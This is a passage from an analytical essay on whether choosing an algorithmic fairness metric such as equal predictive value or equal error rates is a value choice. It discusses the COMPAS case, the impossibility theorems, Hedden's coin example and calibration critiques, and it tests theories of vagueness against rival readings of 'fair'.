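Chouldechova examined the data ProPublica released from Broward County, Florida, on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and confirmed both sides' findings. Predictive values were about equal at any cut-off of 4 or higher, and error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs. A large gap in error rates remained even at 7, which some critics had considered a more suitable cut-off than 4.

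The base rates explain much of the gap. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years, which correspond to odds of 1.04 and 0.64. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate under the equation would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

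Given the equation, Northpointe could not have kept predictive values equal and also removed the gap that ProPublica objected to, unless it could predict reoffending far better. The gap may not have had to be as large as it was, since many combinations of error rates satisfy the equation. Neither point shows which side was right about fairness.

The base rates are also open to dispute. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such data often measure crime by arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the recorded gap in reoffending partly reflects a difference in policing. The arithmetic holds for any outcome, including true reoffending, but the rates of true reoffending might be different, and nobody has the data to calculate them.

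### Approximate equality

Nobody expects a real program to have exactly equal rates, and Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. Scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This result describes what happens as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, so a lender can't use it to work out whether allowing a difference of five percentage points would avoid the conflict.

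In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied such tolerances by dividing each rate into steps of one percentage point and counting the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that two groups could have. The count rose from 3,640 when no difference was permitted to 199,314 when the permitted difference was 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations for groups whose base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. There were more combinations when the base rates were close to 50% and when the PPV was high.

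Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in 16 prediction tasks from five real data sets, which covered school results, loans, diabetes and census records. (The study is sometimes said to use 18 data sets, for instance in Dai and Xiao's *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), but it lists five.) For each task, they asked whether some selection of people would have nearly equal PPVs, FPRs and FNRs if 30% of the flags were wrong. Only three of the 32 combinations they tried of a task with a characteristic such as sex or race had no solution.

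Whether a solution existed varied by data set. Taiwanese loan records, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, had a solution whatever share of borrowers the lender flagged. Data from a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, had none. A task about travel times in New York did have solutions, even though the base rates of racial groups differed by slightly more than those in the exam data, but these rates were nearer to 50%.

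These results are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the search chose whom to flag using data on who had defaulted, which a lender doesn't have when making the decision. Bell and colleagues did not train any models to make the selections. They argue that if a suitable selection exists, so does a model that would make it, but that model could simply be a list of the right people. They leave open how to find a usable one.

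Meeting the tolerance can also mean catching fewer defaulters. In the worked example, suppose the program catches 225 defaulters in the first group and 100 in the second, with 40 and 25 false positives. The PPVs are 85% and 80%, the FPRs 8% and 3%, and the FNRs 55% and 50%. All three differences are within five points, even though the base rates are 30 points apart. But the original program caught 80% of defaulters, and this one catches about half. A more accurate program, with 30 false positives in the first group and 18 in the second, could catch 80% of the defaulters in both and still stay within the tolerance.

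A five-point limit can also allow a large relative difference. With false positive rates of 8% and 3%, a good borrower in the first group is about two and a half times as likely to be refused. ProPublica similarly complained that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label members of one group. So a tolerance makes the conflict less severe, but people still have to decide how large the tolerance should be and whether to measure differences or ratios.

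Dividing the population into smaller groups makes it harder to find solutions that meet the metrics. Bell and colleagues note that when a lender compares groups defined by both race and sex, the largest gap in base rates is at least as big as when it compares groups by race or sex alone, and usually bigger.

### Two results from 2026

Later work has looked for limits that do not depend on a particular trio of metrics. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data have different distributions and a program passes every fairness test on a finite list, there is always another test that it fails. In this sense, no finite checklist can certify that a program is fair.

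A test in this theorem compares the two groups' averages of some quantity, which can be any function of their data, such as whether a person is flagged. Two groups of borrowers may have the same average income while incomes in one are much more spread out. A test of average income would miss this difference, but a test of average squared income would detect it. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test measures the arrow along one direction, so every test in a finite list can read zero even when the arrow has some length. A test along the arrow itself will then detect the difference.

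The theorem assumes only that the list is finite and that the groups' data differ. Unlike the earlier results, it applies even when base rates are equal. To show that every finite list can be passed by groups that differ, Matsui Smola and Smola also assume that the data can take infinitely many values. Their framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and excludes definitions of fairness that compare individuals or depend on causes.

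This limit differs from a conflict between metrics. A program might meet every proposed metric and still fail some further test, but that test might concern a difference that nobody thinks is unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. They also show that a finite list of metrics can be enough if people care about only a limited class of tests, such as comparisons of a fixed set of averages. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but a weaker reason to think that "fair" is contested.

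A second theorem in the same work, which does assume unequal base rates, is more relevant to the analysts. It considers three properties a score might have: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in both groups for each score. Unless it predicts perfectly, a score that carries any information about the outcome cannot have more than one of these properties. Requiring each score to mean the same in both groups is stricter than requiring equal PPV, because the score must be equally reliable across groups for people with low scores as well as high ones.

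*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) examines what must be given up to satisfy a single measure of fairness. The measure is the average loss from a program's decisions for everyone outside a group, divided by the average loss for people in the group. The loss can be the share of wrong predictions or any other quantity that is never negative. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal.

Than attributes inequality to the limits of data, of the task and of the model, with a theorem for each. The theorem about data assumes that a perfect rule exists but that the program must learn to make yes-or-no predictions from a finite sample. For any learning method, some possible population gives an expected ratio of at least 1/4. Than sets a minimum for the denominator so that the ratio cannot become infinite. The bound alone does not support Than's conclusion that inequality is unavoidable even with clean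 data, because a perfectly equal program would have a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound.

The theorem about the task is more informative. It assumes that no rule can avoid some errors for people in the group, for example because their defaults are partly a matter of luck. Suppose the best possible program makes errors for 20% of the people in one group and 5% of those in another group of the same size, or 12.5% overall. If the lender requires equal error rates, the overall rate cannot be lower than 20%, because the lender cannot improve the predictions for the first group and must make them worse for the second. The theorem about models gives the same bound when a better rule exists but the lender's type of model cannot represent it.

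Neither bound depends on a conflict between metrics. Even if the two analysts agreed to compare only the share of wrong predictions, they might still disagree about whether to make the program less accurate for one group to match its accuracy for the other.

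## Why choosing a fairness metric is a value choice

The theorems prove that a lender cannot meet certain formulas together, but not that fairness requires each of those formulas. Suppose the lender's marketing department wanted the program to flag exactly twice as many people in one group as in the other. This target would usually conflict with equal error rates, but the conflict would teach us nothing about the word "fair", because nobody thinks that fairness requires the target. The same is true of the analysts' dispute if only one of their metrics has anything to do with fairness. In that case one analyst is right, and the theorem shows only that the lender would have to give up the right metric to meet the other one.

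The argument therefore needs two more premises:

- More than one metric has a serious claim to be a requirement of fairness.
- Facts and logic do not rank those claims. Two people could know everything about the borrowers, reason without mistakes and still choose different metrics.

The second premise also applies to choosing which side of the road to drive on. The first premise distinguishes choosing a fairness metric from that choice, because people have moral reasons for each metric.

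The two analysts' reasons are examples. The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects both of their metrics in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) but grants that each has intuitive appeal. A good borrower could reasonably complain if a lender violated either one.

### Who bears the errors

In the worked example, two groups of 1,000 borrowers had equal PPVs but unequal false positive rates. The lender can equalise these rates by being stricter with the second group or more lenient with the first. The default figures for these two policies are only illustrative, because they depend on how well the program ranks people by risk.

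| Policy | Good borrowers refused, first group | Good borrowers refused, second group | Loans that end in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPVs | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 140 |
| Equal false positive rates, stricter with the second group | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 | 110 |
| Equal false positive rates, more lenient with the first group | 25 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 290 |

Under equal PPVs, good borrowers in the first group receive most of the wrongful refusals. The stricter policy doesn't help them and denies loans to another 120 good borrowers, although it spares the lender 30 defaults. The lenient policy gives loans to 75 more good borrowers and leads to 150 more defaults. These defaults hurt the lender and the people who default, and they may hurt other customers if the lender raises interest rates to cover the losses.

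More data could make these figures more accurate, but we would still have to decide how many defaults to accept for each loan to a good borrower, and whether a refusal is worse when the applicant's group is already refused more often.

Who an error harms depends on the decision. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out that in bail hearings, a false positive is bad for the defendant and a false negative is good. A false negative is bad for anyone the released defendant goes on to harm. Choosing a metric for bail therefore means weighing defendants against possible victims, as well as one group of defendants against another.

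Facts can still rule some options out. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers screening patients for diabetes when their estimated risk is above 1.5%. This policy misses 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do. A clinic could equalise these rates by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then skip some Asian patients who ought to have the test, or test some white patients whose risk is too low to justify it. Both kinds of error harm the patient, so if 1.5% is the best threshold for every patient, moving it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. This is a strong objection to equal error rates in medicine, but a weaker one in lending, where a refusal harms the borrower and protects the lender, and no threshold is best for both.

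### Records and real qualities

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that fairness methods also depend on assumptions about how recorded data relate to people's real qualities. It separates three "spaces". For a college, the construct space contains the qualities it would like to base its decisions on, such as intelligence and determination. The observed space contains what the college can record, such as test scores and survey answers. The decision space contains the outcomes. On its definition, a decision rule is fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar decisions. Nobody can observe the construct space, so the college has to assume something about it.

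One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that applicants' records reflect their real qualities nearly accurately. A college that accepts this assumption can be fair by giving similar scores to applicants with similar records. If it must either admit or reject each applicant, however, it cannot guarantee this kind of fairness, because any cut-off separates two applicants who are almost identical.

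The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that every group has nearly the same spread of real qualities. Lower test scores in one group would then mean that something about the test or the applicants' circumstances had distorted the scores. A college that accepts this assumption can avoid discrimination by admitting applicants from each group at similar rates, as statistical parity requires.

Each method fails when the other's assumption is true. If a test underrates one group, a college that treats similar scores similarly will carry the test's bias into its admissions. If the groups really differ in qualifications, a college that uses statistical parity will reject some applicants while admitting less qualified ones from the other group.

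These disagreements are partly factual. Researchers can study whether a test underrates a group, and Friedler and colleagues cite a study which found that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, work differently for African-American students. If people disagreed only about that, better evidence could end the dispute. But Friedler and colleagues also give "we're all equal" a second interpretation, that the groups may differ but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the causes, such as poor local schools, were outside the applicants' control. No study of the test could confirm or refute this. The college must also decide which qualities matter, and people who disagree about that disagree about what college places are for. The college could look for what applicants have achieved by the time they apply, the potential they were born with, or what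 they could have done with a different class background.

The framework gives the two premises only indirect support, because it contrasts similar treatment of individuals with equal results for groups, whereas the two analysts disagree about PPV and error rates. Both analysts calculate their metrics from recorded defaults, so both could believe that "what you see is what you get" and still disagree. Someone who distrusts the record of defaults has a reason to prefer statistical parity to either metric, because statistical parity does not use recorded outcomes.

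### Formal and substantive opportunity

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) connects the metrics to an older disagreement in political philosophy. Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions go to the best-qualified people, whatever their family, race or sex. Substantive equality of opportunity requires that people also have a real chance to become qualified. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the difference with a society that recruits its warriors through an open contest. The contest meets the formal requirement because any child may enter, but it fails the substantive one because only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win.

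Arif Khan and colleagues add that winners gain further advantages and losers fall further behind. A borrower with a poor credit record may get a loan only at a very high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the next lender sees an even worse record.

On their reading, the formal ideal requires a program to ignore irrelevant characteristics and to measure relevant ones equally accurately for every group. The analyst who wants equally reliable flags has something close to this in mind. They class statistical parity and equal error rates as attempts at the substantive ideal. Both rest on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. If so, the impossibility theorems reflect a clash between two value systems, which philosophers would expect.

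This classification is convincing for statistical parity but doubtful for equal error rates. A program that predicted every default correctly would have equal error rates, but it would do nothing to improve the future chances of people whose poverty leads them to default. Equal error rates protect people who would repay, whichever group they come from, and that is a rather formal idea. So the two analysts may both accept the formal ideal and disagree about what it means to measure everyone equally accurately. If anything, this strengthens the first premise, because it suggests that even people who agree about merit can have reasons to prefer different metrics.

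The premises face three objections, and what kind of dispute the analysts are having depends on which of them, if any, succeeds. If someone can show that one metric is correct, at least one analyst is mistaken. If each metric is right in its own context, "fair" is ambiguous, or nearly so, and the analysts resemble the lawyer and the statistician. If no metric is a good account of fairness, they are arguing about a badly posed question.

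### Hedden's coins

Hedden describes an obviously fair program and checks which metrics it fails. Any metric it fails cannot be necessary for fairness. Real programs are too controversial for this purpose, so Hedden uses an example with coins.

Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. The people then go at random into room A or room B. A program predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and flags them if it is above 0.5. The program doesn't use the room assignments, and no other program could be expected to predict as well.

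In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten people have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People flagged | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
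| FNR | 10% | 40% |

The gaps arise because most of the coins in room A are clear cases, while those in room B are all close calls. The theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved does not explain them, since the base rates are equal. Yet the program does not seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Hedden considers eleven metrics and shows that the program fails ten of them. The exception is calibration within groups, which it passes because coins labelled 0.75 land heads three-quarters of the time in either room.

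If the argument is sound, both analysts are wrong, because it rules out equal PPV as well as equal error rates. The analyst who wants equally reliable flags could ask for calibrated scores instead, which express a similar idea, but the other analyst has no similar alternative.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes similar cases. In one case, the same trial system serves two counties. Its false conviction rate is higher for Muslims than for Christians in one county and lower in the other. Anyone who requires equal error rates would have to call the same system biased against both Muslims and Christians.

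Hedden limits the conclusion to predictions, not the decisions that people base on them, and he accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He compares a fair program to a congestion charge that weighs heavily on poorer drivers. The city may do better to keep the charge as it is and cut taxes for low earners. A lender might likewise keep a calibrated program and use a different threshold for each group.

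But the lender would then have to choose the thresholds, and the analysts could continue their argument over that choice. *What Is Fairness?* leads to a similar result. It applies its concept of fairness only to actions, and it leaves open value judgements such as which characteristics deserve protection and how treatment should vary with merit.

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck et al., 2022) disputes Hedden's comparison of people to coins. It observes that a coin's label depends only on that coin, which can be tossed a thousand times. Nobody can release one defendant a thousand times, so the developers of COMPAS had to use data about other people. An insurer could similarly set a driver's premium from that driver's own record or from the accidents of people of the same age and sex. Several philosophers think the second method is to some extent wrong because it does not treat the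 driver as an individual, although a good enough purpose can justify it. The paper suggests that predictions based on other people's data may be fair only if the harm from their errors falls proportionately on different groups, which equal error rates might ensure.

This reply shows only that fairness might require equal error rates, and Viganò and colleagues claim no more than that. It also has trouble with another of Hedden's examples. He replaces the coins with any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and the labels with any perfectly calibrated program, and again assigns people to the rooms at random. The error rates may still differ between rooms, but nobody seems to suffer because of their room.

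A better answer may be that the rooms are not social groups. Hedden grants that nobody has a history of oppressing the people in room B, and that the rooms do not influence how the coins land. Someone could hold that fairness requires equal error rates only between groups with such a history, and the coin example would not refute that view.

Another reply is to challenge calibration. Hedden's positive argument for it is that a given score should have the same evidential value whatever a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with this score, 80% have the predicted outcome, and the rate is the same for Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But it is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old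 white women. So we cannot say what Emily's score means, even though the scores are calibrated by race and by age.

We can't say what it means without knowing which group is the right one for judging Emily's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hedden's coin example avoids the problem because each person in it has only one relevant feature. Hu thinks such simplified cases have misled people about calibration.

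Hu makes the same complaint about other group metrics, and does not conclude that calibration is irrelevant to fairness. So the objection removes calibration's advantage over those metrics without showing that any of them is better.

Hu also discusses a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which a program scores old drivers too harshly at one level of risk and too leniently at another, compared with young drivers. Eva thinks the errors offset each other and that the program is fair to both age groups, although it is not calibrated for them. Hu replies that this is little consolation to the old drivers who get the harsh scores. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration for a simpler reason. It argues that we do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why programs should face a different standard.

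One possible compromise is to require Spanning, a criterion weaker than calibration that Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Spanning is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases, so this part of the conflict would disappear if fairness required only Spanning. But anyone who values full calibration would need a reason to accept the weaker criterion.

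Hedden makes a strong case that fairness does not always require equal error rates. But equal error rates could still matter to fairness without always being required, just as we have a serious reason to keep a promise even though it is sometimes right to break one. Hedden would answer that his program is perfectly fair, so unequal error rates do not count against it even slightly. Viganò and colleagues, following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, say that a factor can matter morally in some cases without mattering in all of them.

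Even if a correct criterion exists, the analysts' dispute need not be a simple error, because a concept could remain contested if one side were right but could not show it with arguments the other side ought to accept. No one in the exchange over Hedden's coins has yet produced such arguments.

### One decision, several metrics

People who call different metrics fair may have different decisions in mind. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) describes statistical parity and equal error rates as each defensible in some contexts. Arif Khan and colleagues recommend a mainly formal approach to loans, because a bank needs to know who will repay. They recommend a more substantive approach to college admissions, because people build their qualifications in college. Someone who favours equally accurate predictions in lending need not disagree with someone who favours statistical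 parity in admissions. If all disputes about fair programs were like this, they would end as soon as people said which context they meant.

We can test this objection with a case in which the context is fixed. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) concerns a program that predicts whether reuniting a child with their family will succeed. Fixing the context did not settle the choice of metric, because the program's developers found compelling arguments for each of four metrics in this one task and knew that they could not generally meet them all. They dropped one, which compares the number of false positives with the number of false negatives, because they were unsure what it required. Of the other three, they preferred equal error rates to calibration and equally reliable predictions because equal error rates came closer to the values that they and their stakeholders wanted a definition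 to express.

These developers apparently reached agreement, so their case is better evidence that there are rival reasons than that there are rival parties. The COMPAS dispute has both, because ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about the same scores for the same defendants.

A defender of the objection could divide the context more finely, using calibration to judge the scores and equal error rates to judge the decisions. But a lender with calibrated scores will often need a different cut-off for each group to equalise its error rates. An applicant with a 30% risk of default might then get a loan in one group and a refusal in the other. Anyone who thinks equal risks deserve equal treatment will call this unfair, and will be disagreeing with the person who defends it about the same decision.

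People can also disagree about what a context requires. Arif Khan and colleagues favour the formal approach to lending because providing opportunities is not a bank's main concern. But their own example of a borrower whose credit record keeps getting worse is a good reason to see loans as opportunities. People can agree that a decision is about a loan and still disagree about what lending is for. Buyl and De Bie themselves doubt that every task has one most relevant definition of fairness, and think the answer may be a shifting compromise among the people involved. So the context objection explains some disputes about "fair", but not the one between the two analysts.

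### An unjust world

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, doubt that the metrics are good accounts of fairness at all. They draw on a distinction between ideal theory, in which philosophers describe a perfectly just society and measure ours against it, and non-ideal theory, in which philosophers start from actual injustices and ask what causes them and who should act. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most work on fairness metrics as ideal theory on a small scale, because researchers pick an equality we might expect in a just world and treat any departure from it as unfairness to remove.

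But a lender controls only its own predictions. The other quantities in the formulas, such as the base rates, result from what many people have done over a long time. Fazelpour and Lipton therefore take the impossibility theorems to confirm that we do not live in an ideal world and that no single decision-maker can remove every disparity at once, not that fairness is impossible.

Fazelpour and Lipton also give examples of what the metrics miss. A judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts, has the same error rates for every group but wrongs many of the prisoners. In American higher education, the gap between white and East Asian students and the gap between white and Black students both violate statistical parity. The metric does not distinguish between them, although the first arose despite discrimination against East Asian students and the second because of discrimination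 against Black students.

Enforcing a metric can even harm some of the people it is meant to help. Lipton and colleagues studied admissions software for a graduate program in computer science that had to admit men and women at equal rates without considering their sex. The software did so by favouring applicants in subfields that many women choose, such as human-computer interaction, which left women who applied in subfields with few women, such as machine learning, worse off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the related criticism that fairness research has treated people as isolated when their opportunities depend on social networks and rankings.

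If this is right, asking which metric expresses fairness is like asking whether health is a normal temperature or a normal pulse. The analysts should ask why one group defaults more often and who could change that. If many of its members have insecure jobs, the lender might help them more by letting them pause repayments than by adjusting its flags.

This is good advice, but until the causes change, the lender still has to decide whom to refuse. Fazelpour and Lipton accept that a decision-maker who cannot close every gap needs value judgements to decide which ones to address. One analyst might care most about good borrowers who are wrongly refused, and the other about a consistent standard of risk, even if neither believes that a formula defines fairness.

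Fairness metrics can conflict even without injustice. In Hedden's example, people received their coins at random, and the best possible program still had unequal error rates. Older people have more heart disease than younger people, and this difference need not come from injustice, but the same arithmetic applies to a program that predicts the disease. A more just society would probably have smaller differences in default rates between ethnic groups, but its lenders and doctors would still have to choose between fairness metrics in some cases.

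The objection does make it harder to infer conflicting ideals directly from conflicting formulas. Two crude measures of the same thing can conflict, just as two imperfect tests for a disease can give one patient different results. The case for a value choice is stronger when we can describe the complaint behind each metric without mentioning a formula. For example, good borrowers in one group can object that they are more likely to be refused than good borrowers in the other group. If the lender removes that difference by using a separate cut-off for each group, a refused applicant can object that someone no safer got a loan.

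## What theories of vagueness say about rival fairness metrics

If a theory of vagueness could account for the two analysts' dispute, there would be little reason to call "fair" contested as well as vague. The best-known theories are epistemicism, degree theories, contextualism and supervaluationism.

We can test them on two readings of "fair". On reading C, a program is fair if it has equal PPVs, so that its flags are equally reliable for both groups. On reading E, a program is fair if it has equal FPRs and equal FNRs. The worked example, with 1,000 borrowers in each group, has a program for each reading. Each cell gives the figure for the group in which half the borrowers default, then the figure for the group in which a fifth do.

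| | Equal-PPV program | Equal-error program |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 80% and 80% | 80% and 50% |
| FPR | 20% and 5% | 20% and 20% |
| FNR | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Fair on reading C? | Yes | No |
| Fair on reading E? | No | Yes |

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists hold that some exact number of grains is the smallest number that makes a heap, but that nobody can know what it is. One step of the sorites argument is therefore false. We accept all the steps because each one, taken alone, is almost certainly true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we go wrong only when we round a tiny chance of error down to zero.

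Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, explains our ignorance of where a vague word's boundary lies by how words get their meanings. The boundary of "heap" depends on how a great many people use the word, and we can't predict where it falls. Suppose the smallest heap has 10,000 grains. If a few people had spoken slightly differently, the smallest heap would have had 10,001, and anyone who believes the number is 10,000 would probably still have believed it. Their belief is right only by luck, so it is not knowledge.

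This explanation could apply to the lender's tolerance for unequal error rates. Perhaps "fair" applies to a gap of 2.3 percentage points but not to one of 2.4. Many people find such a sharp cutoff incredible, but if there were one, the explanation would show why nobody knew where it was.

Williamson's account is much less convincing for the choice between C and E. He explains why we cannot locate a boundary among cases that are almost alike, but nobody would confuse the equal-error program, which refuses 160 good borrowers in the second group, with the equal-PPV program, which refuses 40. With a million possible boundaries, each has a negligible chance of being the right one, so we overlook that chance. But if either C or E is the correct reading of "fair", at least one of them has a considerable chance of being correct. The philosopher Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear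 having just passed the threshold of old age, whereas a refused borrower can rationally fear that the lender has chosen the wrong standard of fairness.

Williamson's explanation also makes the boundary depend on how people use the word. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, shows why this is awkward for moral words. In her example, a couple are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data about how people in their community use the word "permissible". The couple, both expert philosophers of language, work through the data and discover that the abortion is permissible. Usage data might reasonably settle whether someone is bald, but it seems absurd that it could settle whether an abortion is permissible.

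Schoenfield uses this example against the view that moral words lack precise meanings and that small changes in usage alter what they mean. Williamson thinks the meanings are precise, but his explanation relies on the same sensitivity to usage. If the anthropologist brought the analysts a thousand pages on how people use "fair", they would learn something about English and perhaps about public opinion, but not whether the lender should refuse another 120 good borrowers. The example is less persuasive to someone who thinks fairness is just a social convention, since Schoenfield assumes that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

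An epistemicist could avoid the problem the anthropologist raises by locating the hidden boundary outside language. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) gives the example of orangutans. Nature may divide them from other animals at a precise point that we will never discover, and "orangutan" would then have an exact boundary even if our usage is too messy to create one. Fairness might similarly be a feature of the world that matches C or E, in which case one analyst is mistaken about a moral fact. But this would be ordinary moral ignorance, which a good argument might remove, and Williamson's account of why we cannot know where a heap begins would not help explain it.

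In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) argues that several recent objections to an epistemicist account of moral vagueness fail. If Hawthorne is right, there may be an exact point at which a gap in error rates becomes unfair. Someone would still have to show that choosing between C and E means looking for such a point.

### Degree theories

On a degree theory, a sentence can be partly true, with a degree of truth that is usually a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). "A million grains make a heap" is true to degree 1, and removing a grain lowers the degree very slightly, if at all. Each step of the sorites argument is therefore true or very nearly true, but the tiny errors add up. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) describes fuzzy logic, which uses such degrees, as the dominant way of modelling vagueness among computer scientists.

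Degrees of truth work well for a single metric. If a program's false positive rates (FPRs) for two groups are 10% and 12%, we can give "the FPRs are equal" a degree of 0.98. But to say how fair the whole program is, we have to combine the metrics.

One simple method starts with two scores. Let *c* be 1 minus the gap in PPV, and let *e* be 1 minus the gap in FPR or FNR, whichever is larger. The equal-PPV program then has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0.85, while the equal-error program has *c* = 0.7 and *e* = 1. If *w* is the weight we give to equally reliable flags, the overall degree of fairness is

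F = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*e*

This comes to 0.85 + 0.15*w* for the equal-PPV program and 1 − 0.3*w* for the equal-error program. The equal-PPV program is fairer if *w* is more than a third, and the equal-error program if it is less. The analysts could agree on the formula and every figure in the table and still have the same argument about *w*.

Equal weights are no more neutral, because the choice of scale can reverse the result even when the weights stay the same. With *w* = 0.5, the equal-PPV program wins by 0.925 to 0.85 if we measure inequality by subtracting one rate from the other. If we instead divide the smaller rate by the larger, the equal-PPV program's *e* becomes 5/20, or 0.25, and the equal-error program's *c* becomes 50/80, or 0.625. The equal-error program then wins by about 0.81 to 0.63.

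Fuzzy logic's standard rule for combining sentences uses no weights and gives "P and Q" the degree of whichever part is less true. If fairness means equal reliability *and* equal error rates, the programs score 0.85 and 0.7 when we subtract, and 0.25 and 0.625 when we divide, so the choice of scale again determines which program counts as fairer. Applying the rule here also means treating both metrics as part of fairness, which someone who accepts only reading C will reject.

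Another difficulty is that a single numerical score implies that, of any two programs, one is fairer or they are equally fair. Dougherty discusses the view that creativity doesn't always work this way, and that Michelangelo was neither more nor less creative than Mozart, nor exactly as creative. The philosopher Ruth Chang says they are "on a par". Perhaps the two programs are on a par in fairness, in which case a single score would misrepresent them.

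Parity would not make "fair" any less vague. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, could begin with Michelangelo and end with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. There seems to be no exact point at which the comparison with Mozart becomes clear. The same would happen if we repeatedly made the equal-PPV program's flags slightly less reliable for one group. The philosopher John Broome thinks that cases like Michelangelo and Mozart are themselves examples of vagueness. But even on his view, anyone who wanted a single fairness score would have to supply the weights.

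### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that the boundary of a vague word shifts with the situation of use. When we compare a pile of sand with the same pile minus one grain, the two look so similar that we apply the same word to both, so the boundary never falls between them. This explains why each step of the sorites argument seems right when we examine it, even though no single boundary would make all the steps true.

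A similar shift might affect someone undecided about the lender. They may call the equal-PPV program fair when shown the PPVs, then unfair a minute later when shown the FPRs. The change could easily come from what they were attending to.

The analysts, however, have looked at the whole table together and still disagree. A contextualist could say that the standard for "fair" depends on each speaker's purposes. One analyst wants to price risk accurately and the other wants to protect good borrowers, so each would be telling the truth by their own standard. But then, like the lawyer and the statistician, they would not be disagreeing. If the contextualist says instead that their conversation has one common standard, the contextualist must explain whose purposes set it, and the analysts would probably disagree about that.

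Schoenfield raises a more general problem for theories that tie a vague word to our purposes. If I tell you that my neighbour is the tall person in the crowd, I am using "tall" to help you find my neighbour, and that purpose helps to fix how tall someone has to be. We usually have a further aim like this when we use a vague word, but with moral words we often just want to know whether the act is permissible. "Fair" sometimes works like "tall", as when a compliance officer uses it to pick out the programs that a regulator will accept. But the analysts want to know whether the program is fair, and no other purpose fixes the answer for them.

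### Supervaluationism

Kit Fine applied supervaluationism to vagueness in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) quotes his rough definition of vagueness as "deficiency of meaning". We have never settled on one cut-off for "tall", so supervaluationists consider all the admissible ways of making the word precise, called precisifications. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on all of them and superfalse if it is false on all of them. If it is true on some and false on others, it is neither true nor false. "A man of 1.8 metres is tall" has no truth value, but "he is either tall or not tall" is supertrue, because every cut-off puts him on one side or the other.

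This gives an answer to the sorites argument. Every precisification of "heap" has a smallest heap, so the premise that one grain never makes a difference is superfalse. For the same reason, "some number of grains is the smallest heap" is supertrue. But no claim that a particular number is the smallest heap is supertrue, because the number varies between precisifications.

The two readings of "fair" produce the same pattern. Assume that the groups have different base rates and that C and E are the admissible precisifications, both requiring exact equality. Consider only programs that make some correct flags and some false positives in each group.

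1. On reading C, some such program is fair, for example the equal-PPV program.
2. On reading E, some such program is fair, for example the equal-error program.
3. "Some such program is fair" is true on both readings, so it is supertrue.
4. By Chouldechova's equation, no such program can have equal PPVs, equal FPRs and equal FNRs.
5. Every such program therefore fails at least one reading, and none is supertruly fair.

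Adding another reading, such as statistical parity, does not change this as long as some program of the same kind satisfies it. But if the readings were loosened to allow gaps as wide as some of those that Bell and colleagues studied, a program might meet both and be supertruly fair.

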